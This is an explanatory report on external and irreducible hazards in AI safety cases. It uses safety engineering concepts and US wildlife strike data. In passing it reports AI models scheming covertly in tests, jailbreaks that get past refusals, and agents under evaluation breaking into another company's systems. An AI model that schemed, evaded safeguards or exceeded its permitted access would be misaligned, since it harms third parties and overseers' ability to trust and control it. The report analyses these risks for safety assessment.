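# External Hazards and Residual Risk in AI Safety Cases

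## What is a safety case, and what does it say about the risk that remains?

A safety case is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and military aircraft, and since 2024 researchers and companies have tried to write them for the most capable AI models. The organisation that builds or runs the system makes the argument. A regulator, auditor or board then looks for flaws in it and decides whether to approve the system.

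The people who write a safety case try to show that they have found the ways the system could do harm, that they have dealt with these as far as they reasonably can, and that the remaining risk is small enough to accept. No safety case shows that nothing will go wrong. The remaining risk comes partly from faults inside the system, such as a software error nobody has found, and partly from external hazards such as birds, storms or people who mean harm, which will still exist however well the system is engineered.

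### Hazard, risk and residual risk

The usual vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards. Harm is injury to people, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm. For example, geese feeding beside a runway are a hazard, and a goose going into an engine at take-off is a hazardous event.

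Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. ISO/IEC break the probability down into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm once the event has happened. This breakdown is useful because different people can act on each part. To reduce the risk from bird strikes, for example, an airport can drive birds away, a crew can delay take-off while birds cross the runway, and an engine maker can build blades that survive a strike.

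Residual risk is the risk that remains after these measures. ISO/IEC assume there is always some, so they define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", where the tolerable level depends on the context and the current values of society. They also advise against using "safe" as a label where it adds nothing, because buyers take it as a promise that they cannot be hurt. For example, they prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet".

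By this definition, residual risk depends on the measures actually taken to reduce risk. A developer who installs hardly any safeguards still has a residual risk, and a large one, so calling a risk residual does not mean it was impossible to remove. ISO/IEC also call for the tolerable level to be reviewed when new technology or knowledge makes further improvement affordable, so a risk that was acceptable ten years ago may not be acceptable now.

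### Eliminate, reduce, accept

Safety engineers first try to eliminate a hazard. If they cannot, they reduce the likelihood or severity of the harm, and then somebody has to accept the risk that remains. ISO/IEC rank the measures similarly, with inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last. Design comes first because a property built into a product tends to keep working, whereas guards fail or people bypass them, and users do not always follow instructions. For example, a factory that replaces a toxic solvent with water no longer relies on workers wearing masks to protect them from the solvent.

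In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) apply the same sequence to AI. Developers first try to remove harmful behaviour altogether through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. Some harmful behaviour remains, and users still find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's refusals, so developers then try to reduce it. Feakins and colleagues cite an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Training a model to reason about written safety rules cut its rate of scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of aims its developers did not intend, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. They suggest that the remaining scheming may fall under the residual risk that the developer accepts.

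A rate measured in tests covers only the probability of harm, not its severity, and it may not hold outside the tests. Whether "under 1 per cent" is acceptable depends on what a scheming model could do and how often it would get the chance.

A named person or organization must also be responsible for accepting the residual risk. In safety engineering, this "risk owner" or duty holder decides whether to accept the risk or spend more on reducing it, and the developer has to document what it did about the risk. British regulators expect the owner to keep reducing the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), the point at which any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

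### How the argument fits together

A safety case has three kinds of component. Claims are statements that could be true or false, evidence consists of test results, analyses and records, and arguments are the reasons the evidence supports the claims. Test reports alone are not a safety case, because a reader cannot tell from them why those tests were the right ones or whether they were enough.

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, describe a system small enough to serve as an example. A satellite passes over a region that may contain wildfires. A neural network on board examines the images and, when it detects a fire, alerts a ground station, which passes the location to the emergency services. Much simplified, and with evidence of a plausible kind filled in, the safety case would run like this:

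- **Top claim:** the alert system is sufficiently safe throughout its operating life.
- **Argument:** the system can contribute to harm through two hazards, and it is sufficiently safe if both are under control.
- **Claim about missed fires:** the system places an active fire within 200 metres of its true position, informs the emergency services within three hours of the fire's start, and identifies 95 per cent of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures. *Evidence:* the network's results on images of known fires, and timed trials of the link to the ground.
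- **Claim about false alarms:** the system reports non-existent fires no more often than the present alert service, which averages 52 a month. *Evidence:* a comparison of the two services over the same region.

A reviewer would question the argument that links the two lower claims to the top one. If there is a third hazard that nobody thought of, both lower claims can be true and the top one false. Habli and colleagues therefore attach a separate confidence argument to this link, in which the people writing the safety case explain how they searched for hazardous scenarios and who checked the list.

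If the instrument captures 200 fires in a season, the system can miss ten of them and still meet its requirement, and whoever signs the safety case accepts those misses as residual risk. Fires that the instrument never captures are not counted. No requirement lowers the number of fires either, because the satellite's builders cannot stop people dropping cigarettes or lightning striking dry grass. They can only improve how their system responds.

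### The system boundary and the operating conditions

The system boundary separates what the developer designs or controls from the surrounding environment. The satellite, the network and the link to the ground are inside it, while the fires, the smoke and the fire crews are outside. Where the developer draws this boundary determines which failures count as the system's own and which count as external events.

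A related idea is the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed and permitted to work. The term comes from automated driving, where a driverless shuttle might be permitted to run only on certain streets, in daylight, and below a certain speed. Narrowing the domain is one way to reduce risk, because a shuttle that stays in the depot on foggy days has less need for sensors that work in fog.

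Defining the operating context is only a partial answer, since fog can come down in the middle of a journey. Habli and colleagues therefore ask for two claims in their template, that the system is sufficiently safe within its defined operating context and that it remains so outside it. People also use systems in ways the supplier did not intend. ISO/IEC require designers to consider such use if anyone who knows how people behave could have predicted it, and call it "reasonably foreseeable misuse". A hostile or careless user may therefore belong in the safety case even when outside the system boundary.

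The conditions of use for a general-purpose AI model are so broad that specifying the domain rules out very little. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) describe the operational context mainly in terms of who can use the model and how, and they expect that context often to involve many people using the model for open-ended purposes. The harm may also depend on factors outside the model. Habli and colleagues point out that a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon does no damage of that kind until it is used by a novice with hostile intent and access to the necessary resources.

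### From Windscale to frontier AI

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor. According to Habli and colleagues, they were meant to move regulation away from detailed rules. The regulator would set goals, and the operator, who knew the plant better, would show how it met them. Other British industries followed, usually after a disaster of their own. Offshore oil and gas adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham crash of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

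How well safety cases work is less certain than their spread might suggest. Habli and colleagues, who advocate safety cases, concede that industries adopted them because the method looked sensible, without conclusive evidence that it helps. The official review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 drew attention to how a safety case can degenerate into paperwork. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective. This is weak support, but better evidence would be hard to get where accidents are rare.

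Two 2024 papers applied safety cases to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed a framework for arguing that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, defined as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Buhl and colleagues then wrote that every such case needs a scope, safety objectives, arguments and evidence. In their illustrative sketch, a company offers a model to anyone with a free online account. The objective is to keep the yearly probability that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, and the evidence includes capability tests, expert consultation and reports from outside testers. The sketch allows for a year of expected improvement in how people prompt the model and build tools around it, after which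 the developer must prepare a new case.

If a developer can argue from inability, showing that a model cannot help anyone build a weapon, it matters little how many people ask. Buhl and colleagues recognised that this argument would not remain available, and that developers of more dangerous models would have to argue that their safeguards hold or that the model will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. Once the argument rests on safeguards, it has to account for the number and persistence of hostile users.

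Anthropic and Google DeepMind soon wrote safety cases into their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute started a research programme on them. In September 2026, OpenAI published early guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company holds that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward). It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those of aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

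According to 卜's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI requires the documentation for a training run to cover alignment training, containment of the model in a sandbox, and live monitoring. A member of another team writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses, and the training team has to answer it. Each of the senior leaders who review the result can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, training pauses automatically. OpenAI has since dismissed Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme, along with Korbak and Balesni, according to their open letter of October 2026, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

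### The complaint from safety engineering

People trained in the older industries think much of this work starts too late. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name and prestige of safety cases without the practice that earned that prestige. In aerospace or nuclear power, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and keep revising it until they scrap the machine. In the AI literature, the argument tends to appear when the model is finished, and amounts to saying that the developer tested it and found nothing bad enough to stop the release. An aircraft, they observe, is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in a test. Tests such as firing birds at a propeller are only some of the many checks.

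This criticism is a little harsh on the earlier papers, as Feakins and colleagues partly acknowledge. Buhl and colleagues discuss keeping a case up to date throughout a system's life, and Clymer's group noted that developers could adapt its framework to decisions about training. Practice has also changed since then. OpenAI's September guidelines cover training runs, well before release, and its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, organizes the company's safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to public release.

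The other half of the complaint, about hazard analysis, has held up better. Feakins and colleagues find that AI safety cases concentrate on a few catastrophic capabilities and are unclear about what counts as a hazard. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a slightly wrong goal in a trained model is a hazard if it could cause any harm, even if the damage could never reach billions of dollars. The size of the damage belongs in the estimate of severity. OpenAI's guidelines do not settle what counts as a hazard, because they start from safeguards and procedures, and a developer can work through a list of safeguards without asking which hazard each one addresses.

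Feakins and colleagues accept that some risks will always remain, even after a full hazard analysis. Their example is a model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model gets this knowledge from its training data, and they think the data is so vast that developers cannot design the knowledge out completely and can only add layers of further training and guardrails. Feakins and colleagues may be right, but how much of the material a developer could filter out is an engineering question, and the source they cite here is itself a study of such filtering.

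Jailbreaks begin with a person the developer does not control, and no choice of training data will stop people from attempting them. Aircraft engine makers have faced the same difficulty with birds for decades. They can strengthen the blades and test them against bird strikes, but this does not reduce the number of birds near an airfield. Careful engineering over a system's whole life makes such hazards less likely to do damage when they occur, but has much less effect on how often they occur. A safety argument must therefore account for hazards that no redesign removes.

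## What makes a hazard external, and what makes it irreducible?

A hazard is external if it starts outside the system boundary. It is irreducible if the party responsible cannot practicably reduce its rate of arrival to zero. A hazard can have either property without the other, although the two often occur together and safety documents sometimes treat them as one.

Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), links being external with being irreducible in its definition. *External Hazards* (2023), ONR's guide for inspectors, defines external hazards as natural or man-made hazards that originate outside a nuclear site and its processes. ONR concludes that the operator therefore has little or no control over the initiating event and cannot eliminate the hazard, which is the first step in safety engineering. ONR expects the operator to control internal hazards, such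 as a fire on the site, in some form.

That "therefore" holds for earthquakes and storms, but ONR's own practice shows that it does not always hold. ONR counts subsidence as an external hazard even within the site, presumably because the operator has as little control over it as over an earthquake elsewhere. ONR also asks planning authorities to consult it about proposed developments near nuclear sites, since a new neighbour might bring a risk of fire, toxic release or flooding. The planning authority can refuse permission for a chemical works next door, which the operator has no power to do.

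If we keep origin and removability apart, there are four combinations:

| | Somebody can practicably remove it | Nobody can practicably remove it |
|---|---|---|
| **Starts outside the system** | A rubbish tip that draws gulls to an airport | Migrating geese, storms |
| **Starts inside the system** | A software error | Wrong predictions where the same input has more than one right answer |

The gulls are external to the airport, and its managers may have no power over the tip that attracts them. But the local council can close the tip, and most of the gulls will then go elsewhere. Nobody can divert migrating geese in a similar way.

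Wrong predictions are the least familiar case. Suppose a network has to predict from a single camera image whether the car ahead will turn left or right, and identical images precede left and right turns equally often. Even the best possible network will be wrong half the time. These errors are the network's own, but neither more training images nor a larger network will reduce them. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, distinguishes them from the errors of a model too simple for its task, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. More data will not remove the straight line's errors either, but a better model will, so people disagree about whether to call those errors irreducible.

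### From exposure to harm

To see which part of a risk is irreducible, it helps to split the risk into four terms:

expected harm = exposure × demand rate per unit of exposure × vulnerability × severity

Exposure is the amount of use, counted in flights, hours or conversations. The demand rate is how often the hazard reaches the system per unit of use. Vulnerability is the probability that the system fails when this happens, and severity is the average harm per failure. Multiplying these four quantities gives the expected annual harm if exposure covers a year.

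In this invented example, a drone delivery firm flies 50,000 trips a year, and one trip in 1,000 meets a violent gust of wind. That is 50 gusts a year. One gust in 20 brings the drone down, so the firm can expect 2.5 crashes a year. At £2,000 of damage per crash, the expected harm is £5,000 a year.

The firm cannot reduce the number of gusts over the city, but it can fit stronger motors, so that only one gust in 40 brings a drone down, and parachutes that cut the damage per crash to £500. Together these reduce the expected harm to £625, an eighth of what it was. When people call a hazard irreducible, they are usually right about its demand rate at most. Engineers and managers can still change the other three terms.

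Even the demand rate is rarely completely fixed. Suppose the windiest fifth of the trips meet 40 of the 50 gusts, and the firm cancels those trips. It now flies 40,000 trips and meets ten gusts, so the demand rate has fallen from one in 1,000 trips to one in 4,000. In this report, "irreducible" means that the rate cannot practicably reach zero, even if it can be lowered.

Computer scientists who study faults reached a similar analysis. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) says that an external fault can harm a system only if the system already has an internal weakness. A cosmic ray corrupts a computer's memory because the shielding is too thin, and an intruder gets in because a programmer forgot to check the length of an input. The paper calls the weakness a vulnerability, whereas here the word means the probability that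 the system fails. It also notes that designers sometimes leave a weakness deliberately, to save money or make the system easier to use. An external cause therefore doesn't show whether the designer took reasonable care. Leaving a weakness can be reasonable, since shielding, for example, costs money and adds weight.

Safety targets often cover only one of the four terms. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives "no more than once in a million demands" as an example of a bound engineers might have to justify. This bound limits only vulnerability, so a service that receives ten million demands a year could satisfy it and still fail ten times a year.

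AI developers similarly tend to measure only what a model can do. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) reports that published attempts to estimate AI risk consist largely of capability measurements, which it treats as inputs to a risk estimate rather than the estimate itself. Testing whether a model can assist a cyberattack helps estimate how much damage an attacker could do with it, but not how many attackers there are or whom they want to attack.

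Two complications affect the arithmetic. The first is that, according to ONR's guide, an external hazard can strike a whole facility at once, including the safety systems and the roads and power lines outside. Suppose a facility has a pump and a backup, and each fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are unrelated, both will fail together once in 10,000 demands. But if a flood disables both pumps, the backup adds almost no protection. Engineers therefore have to estimate vulnerability separately for each hazard instead of simply multiplying the safeguards' failure rates.

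The other complication is that the terms can influence each other. Unlike geese, which don't cross a runway more often when an airline buys weaker engines, people who attack a system respond to its defences. They may give up if the system resists them, or tell their friends if it doesn't.

### Random, or only poorly understood

Engineers divide uncertainty into two types. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance variation in the world. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and further study can reduce it. These types do not necessarily match the two columns of the table above, so the random hazards are not necessarily the ones that remain.

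We treat the result of a coin toss as random, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict it better than chance. The uncertainty then comes from ignorance. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, define the two types of uncertainty relative to the modeller. Uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none.

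According to *The Role of Epistemic Uncertainty Estimations in Seismic Safety Decision Making*, simpler models of earthquake shaking have more aleatory variability than detailed ones, because the effects they leave out appear as scatter. For example, if a model ignores the soil under a building, the differences between soft and hard ground will look like chance. Adding soil to the model removes some of this apparent randomness, even though the ground itself hasn't changed.

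*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) separates uncertainty that is irreducible only within a chosen model from uncertainty built into a physical theory. Uncertainty about when a radioactive atom will decay is of the second kind, but very little of the uncertainty in a safety case is. Even when everyone agrees to treat a hazard as random, the estimate of its frequency depends on what we know. Li, in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, gives the example of wind on a building. The wind varies by chance, but engineers infer its long-term pattern from limited records, and more records improve the estimate.

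More data of the same sort may not help, however. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a small construction, which we can picture as a machine with two buttons. A fair coin toss sets a hidden switch to heads or tails. Button A displays heads or tails at random, regardless of the switch's position. Button B displays the switch's position. An observer who presses A a million times still has one bit of uncertainty about what B will display, the same as for a fair coin toss. Pressing B once removes all of that uncertainty.

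A common definition in machine learning calls uncertainty epistemic if it goes away with enough data. If the data come only from button A, the uncertainty about B never goes away, so this definition makes it aleatory, although nothing about B is random. Young concludes that reducibility depends on both the uncertainty and the means of getting data. The result holds even if B is imperfect. If B gives the wrong answer one time in ten, Young's formula implies that ten presses of B cut the uncertainty about the switch's effect from about half a bit to less than a hundredth of a bit, while any number of presses of A leaves it unchanged.

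A model's failures may depend on a condition that ordinary conversations almost never reveal but that a specially designed test would expose at once. If the failure rate stays steady however many ordinary conversations the developer collects, the developer may wrongly conclude that the failures are random. Young also considers the intermediate case, in which ordinary data very occasionally include the informative condition. If it appears once in a million conversations, the developer will learn almost nothing from a few thousand.

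Touzet and colleagues hold that uncertainty about advanced AI is largely epistemic, because there is little historical data, outside researchers often lack access to the models, and developers train the models without a blueprint of how they work. They expect this uncertainty to last as long as developers keep building models the way they do now. So uncertainty that could in principle be reduced can still remain when somebody has to sign the safety case.

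Reducing uncertainty about a hazard is also different from reducing the hazard. Harbour masters can predict the tide years ahead but cannot stop it. A mechanic can replace a worn valve even though it is hard to predict when the valve would break. Knowledge reduces harm only if someone can act on it, as when the drone firm grounds its drones because of a gust forecast.

### Where to draw the boundary

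Whether a hazard counts as external depends on where the developer draws the system's boundary. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes two ways to get this wrong. If the boundary is too narrow, it leaves out things the developer is responsible for, and the safety argument never addresses their risks. If it is too wide, the developer has to answer for risks they can't control. Long thinks it is unclear how to apply the established safety methods to advanced AI, because anyone who tries soon runs into unsolved scientific problems. Long identifies these with the problems of agent foundations, which studies the theory of agents and their goals.

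There is considerable evidence that narrow system boundaries cause trouble. Bloomfield and Rushby describe "system failures", in which every component works as its designers specified but the combination fails. They list the Fukushima nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes among recent disasters that were wholly or partly of this type. They believe such failures often happen because engineers consider the machine and its immediate users but overlook the organisations and society around them. They expect AI to make this worse, because a system that handles ordinary language becomes involved in far more of its users' lives and work than its designers may have expected.

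Jatho and colleagues studied two systems, one that monitors drug prescriptions and one that recognises faces for the police and criminal courts. They used a method of hazard analysis that covers people and institutions as well as equipment, and in both cases they found hazards that nobody had identified before.

Examples of boundaries that are too large are harder to find, perhaps because nobody can finish a safety case that has one. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting that Columbia University co-organised, mentions the question of whether air pollution is part of car safety. A carmaker can reduce its own cars' exhaust emissions, but if its safety case had to show that a city's air was fit to breathe, the case would depend on power stations, other carmakers and the wind.

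Some AI safety cases have no clear boundary. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its models are unable to scheme. DeepMind described the models and the tests but not the system the models would be used in, so the reviewers could not tell "what object the safety case is assuring". The omission is understandable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds limited practical advice on drawing boundaries for systems that combine parts from several suppliers, as most products built on frontier models do.

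When a system has several suppliers, moving the safety case's boundary can turn an internal fault into an external hazard. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives a worked example of a company, RobotCorp, that builds its product on Google's Gemini 2.5. RobotCorp's safety case covers the agent as RobotCorp has configured it. The underlying agent, as supplied, lies outside the boundary, along with the internet and the law.

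Suppose that training has left Gemini with a tendency to misread a certain kind of instruction. In Google's safety case, this is an internal fault, and Google can try to remove it by further training. In RobotCorp's safety case, the same tendency is an external hazard. It can appear whenever a user gives that kind of instruction. RobotCorp cannot retrain the model, but it can check the model's output, restrict what the agent may do, or find another supplier.

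RobotCorp has drawn its boundary sensibly, because a promise about a model it cannot inspect would be pointless. But Google may also exclude the problem, on the grounds that it cannot know what its customers will build. Each safety case would then be sound within its own boundary, and nobody would be responsible for the fault. To prevent this, a developer who places a hazard outside the boundary should name the party expected to deal with it and check that this party has agreed.

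### When to call a hazard irreducible

The claim "bird strikes are irreducible" is too vague to check, because its truth depends on which party and which boundary are meant. A reviewer needs to know who cannot remove the hazard, by what means, at what cost and as of what date.

The party is named first because "we cannot remove it" is easily mistaken for "nobody can remove it". In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into systems run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For Hugging Face, this was an attack from outside, and it had no say in how OpenAI ran the evaluation. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, objects to describing the agents as having "gone rogue", because this treats their autonomy as the cause and hides OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the break-in possible. In its own safety planning, Hugging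 Face can reasonably assume that it cannot stop other companies' agents from attacking it. OpenAI could not assume the same about its own agents, because it had a say in how the evaluation was run.

The means of reducing a hazard matter for the reason Young gives. The network that predicts turns from a single image cannot do better than chance, but it may detect a flashing indicator if engineers give it two seconds of video. Its error is therefore irreducible only when it is limited to a single image. Developers should list the means they have considered, including different data, a different design and action by somebody else, so that a reviewer can look for one they missed.

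Whether a hazard counts as irreducible depends partly on cost, because unlimited spending could reduce almost any hazard. An airport could in theory put a net over the whole airfield. British practice requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) applies this principle to external hazards as well. An operator who cannot reduce the demand rate from earthquakes must still work on vulnerability and severity, and show that the remaining risk is ALARP.

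The claim also needs a date because knowledge and technology improve. DeepMind limited its scheming argument to the "immediate successors" of the models it had tested, within four months. The external reviewers thought this limit too informal because DeepMind had not tied it to any measurable criterion, and a safety case without one can go out of date unnoticed. A better claim would name the developments that would reopen it, such as a new training method or a cheaper sensor.

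For the airport, a claim that meets the test might be: "As of December 2026, the airport operator cannot keep all gulls off the approach path by any measure on its own land, except at grossly disproportionate cost." An expert on birds could dispute this. A reviewer can also see from it that the operator has considered only its own land, and will ask about the tip.

Whoever claims that a hazard is irreducible should bear the burden of proof, since a developer saves money each time a reviewer agrees that nothing more can be done. Promising to eliminate a hazard that will keep arising is the opposite mistake, because a company may then spend its whole budget on prevention and have nothing ready when prevention fails.

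### Declining to operate

A critic could object that no hazard passes this test, because not operating is always a practicable way to avoid it. An airline could avoid bird strikes by grounding its planes, just as an AI company could avoid hostile users by never releasing a model.

The arithmetic is correct, since the product of the four terms is zero when exposure is zero. But the geese still cross the airfield as often as before. The airline has chosen zero exposure, which leaves its passengers to stay at home or travel by some other means that may be more dangerous. Similarly, if the builders of the wildfire satellite described earlier switched it off, it would never again miss a fire it was supposed to report, but fire crews would lose all the warnings it did give.

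Stopping does not always end the exposure either, so sometimes the only way to avoid it is not to start. A nuclear plant that has shut down still holds spent fuel, and an earthquake can still damage the cooling. A developer who has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot recall the copies.

The objection does show that "irreducible" doesn't mean "acceptable". If a hazard will keep occurring, and the system would often fail with terrible results, the right decision may be not to build the system. A safety case that covers only safeguards, and never the option of operating less or not at all, leaves out one of the four terms.

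There are many choices between full operation and none. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes claims that hold only under stated limits, for example that a system is safe when it takes text from internal sources and only authorised employees use it. A company that accepts these limits avoids most hostile strangers but gives up its public customers. The paper also describes systems that detect when they have left their tested limits and then halt, do less, or hand over to a person. This allows a system to operate more widely, provided that it detects the change in time and that halting is safe, as it is for a chatbot but not for a drone in mid-air.

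## What do wildlife strikes show about a hazard that cannot be removed?

A wildlife strike is a collision between an aircraft and an animal, usually a bird. Strikes are a good test of what "irreducible" means in practice, because airports, airlines and engine makers have worked for decades to reduce the risk but cannot remove birds from the air. The United States has kept an unusually long record of strikes, so we can see which parts of the risk were reduced.

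The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the US, and the Department of Agriculture keep a record of reported wildlife strikes. The FAA's *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024* (2025) lists 319,047 strikes, including 22,372 in 2024. These totals include a small number of strikes on US aircraft abroad. Within the US, reported strikes rose from 22,115 in 2024 to about 24,500 in 2025, according to the FAA's *Frequently Asked Questions and Answers*.

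### From a strike to a lost aircraft

Of the 319,047 reported strikes, 20,901 (about one in 15) damaged the aircraft, and 88 (about one in 3,600) destroyed it or left it beyond repair. About one damaging strike in 240 was this severe. Over the same period, 25 strikes killed 52 people.

If we treat each reported strike as a demand, these ratios are estimates of vulnerability, with "damaged" and "destroyed" as two grades of failure. But they are averages over very different aircraft. The 88 aircraft lost included a drone that a bald eagle attacked. Fifty-nine of the 88 weighed less than 2,250 kilograms at take-off, and only two weighed more than 27,000.

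The chance that a strike destroys the aircraft varies even more by animal than by aircraft. Birds destroyed 53 aircraft in 305,813 strikes, or about one in 5,800. Land mammals, mainly deer, destroyed 35 in 6,391 strikes, or about one in 180. More than half of the losses happened at general aviation airports, which serve private and business flying rather than airlines. The FAA notes that these airports are often in rural areas and lack adequate fencing against large animals.

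An airport fence can keep out deer but not geese. Two-fifths of the 88 destroyed aircraft were lost to animals that the airport's owner could mostly have kept out by paying for a fence. The total of 88 therefore overstates the losses from hazards that cannot be reduced.

### More reports, about the same damage

The FAA divides the number of strikes by the number of aircraft movements (take-offs and landings) to account for changes in traffic. It gives figures since 2000 for 338 airports certificated for passenger service and 115 general aviation airports.

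| Reported strikes per 100,000 movements | 2000 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger-certificated airports, all strikes | 12.70 | 41.29 |
| Passenger-certificated airports, damaging strikes | 1.40 | 1.46 |
| General aviation airports, all strikes | 0.79 | 3.02 |
| General aviation airports, damaging strikes | 0.26 | 0.46 |

At the passenger airports, the demand rate apparently rose from one strike in 7,900 movements to one in 2,400. Vulnerability apparently fell, from 11 per cent of strikes causing damage in 2000 to 3.5 per cent in 2024. The two changes almost cancelled out, so the rate of damage per movement stayed nearly the same.

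These figures more likely reflect increased reporting of harmless strikes than a threefold rise in both how often birds hit aircraft and how well aircraft survive it. Reporting is voluntary, according to *No Fowl Play*, an article on the FAA's website. The average bird in the reports weighed 0.76 kilograms in 2000 and 0.27 kilograms in 2024. If airport staff who used to ignore a dead swallow now report it, the number of reported strikes goes up and the share that do damage goes down, even if the actual strikes haven't changed.

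The share of wildlife strikes that cause damage is a poor measure of safety. It averaged 7 per cent over the 35 years and fell from 18 per cent in 1995 to 4 per cent in 2024, even though 2024 had 823 damaging strikes, more than any earlier year. More than a quarter of all reports are "carcass found" reports, in which staff found a dead animal near a runway and concluded that an aircraft had hit it. These reports usually give no information about damage but still count in the total. Leaving out every report that does not state whether there was damage raises the average from 7 to 10 per cent.

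*No Fowl Play* nonetheless presents a fall in the share from 6 per cent in 1996 to 3.7 per cent in 2024 as an achievement of wildlife management. The FAA's own annual table puts the 1996 share at about 17 per cent. The article also lists the falling weight of the birds among the "positive results", whereas the FAA's annual report attributes it to better reporting of small species.

Better reporting may not account for the whole rise, either. The annual report cites an estimate that, in 2009–2013, 91 per cent of strikes on commercial aircraft at passenger-certificated airports already reached the database. If that is right, complete reporting could have raised the strike rate by only a tenth, but the rate has risen by about three-quarters since then. The estimate may have been too high, people may now report kinds of strike that it left out, or more birds may be hitting aircraft. Among 36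 large North American species that aircraft often strike, 26 have grown in number by more than 10 per cent and five have declined by as much. The net gain is about 35 million birds, or 62 per cent.

### What airports can take credit for

Damaging strikes are harder to overlook than harmless ones, so the number of damaging strikes per aircraft movement is a better measure than the number of reports or the share of strikes that do damage. The FAA divides damaging strikes by height. At passenger airports, the rate below 1,500 feet (about 450 metres), where aircraft are close to the airport, has not risen since 2000, but the rate above that height, on climb and approach, has risen significantly.

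The FAA concludes that wildlife management at airports is "likely responsible" for the stable rate near the ground. The difference between the two heights supports this, because stronger aircraft would have reduced damage at both heights and growing bird populations would tend to increase it at both. Wildlife management mainly affects birds near the ground, where airport staff frighten them off, put up fences, and remove the food and water that attract them.

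FAA's *Some Significant Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States* describes an MD-80 airliner that hit more than 400 blackbirds just after take-off from Dallas-Fort Worth in January 1997. It landed safely, but one engine had to be replaced. The birds had come to feed on an unharvested wheat field on the airport. Airports cannot get rid of blackbirds, but this one could have attracted fewer of them by harvesting its wheat.

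The general aviation airports cast some doubt on FAA's conclusion. They are not under the same legal duty to assess wildlife hazards and plan for them, yet their rate of damage below 1,500 feet has not risen significantly either. The 77 per cent rise in their overall rate of damage comes from strikes higher up. If airports that do less about wildlife have done equally well near the ground, something other than management may be keeping the rate down. However, the 115 airports had only 39 damaging strikes in 2000, 15 in 2007 and 54 in 2024, so year-to-year variation could easily hide a real trend.

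Starting the comparison in 2000 also makes the later years look better, because 2000 was a bad year at passenger airports. These airports averaged 1.17 damaging strikes per 100,000 movements at all heights from 2001 to 2005, and 1.43 from 2020 to 2024, about a fifth more. The FAA attributes the increase to strikes above 1,500 feet, but "stable" is accurate only below that height.

The FAA also points to Canada geese, whose population more than doubled between 1990 and 2018. They rank 15th among the species struck over the whole period but only 26th in 2024. The agency thinks this is probably because airports discourage them from feeding and nesting. It may be right, but the lower rank is weak evidence, because geese would also slip down the list if people reported more strikes on small birds. It would be better to compare the 81 goose strikes in 2024 with the number of geese and flights.

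Airports have probably prevented a good deal of damage near the ground. Proving this would require a comparison with similar airports that did nothing, but all passenger-certificated airports have now carried out wildlife assessments and written plans. The work seems to pay for itself, since the FAA cites an analysis of 24 airports shared by civil and military aircraft where the benefits of wildlife programmes were seven times their cost. An operator required to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable would find it hard to justify not having such a programme. It is harder to decide whether the operator should spend more, because the seven-to-one ratio is an average and does not measure the benefit of additional spending.

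### Beyond the airport fence

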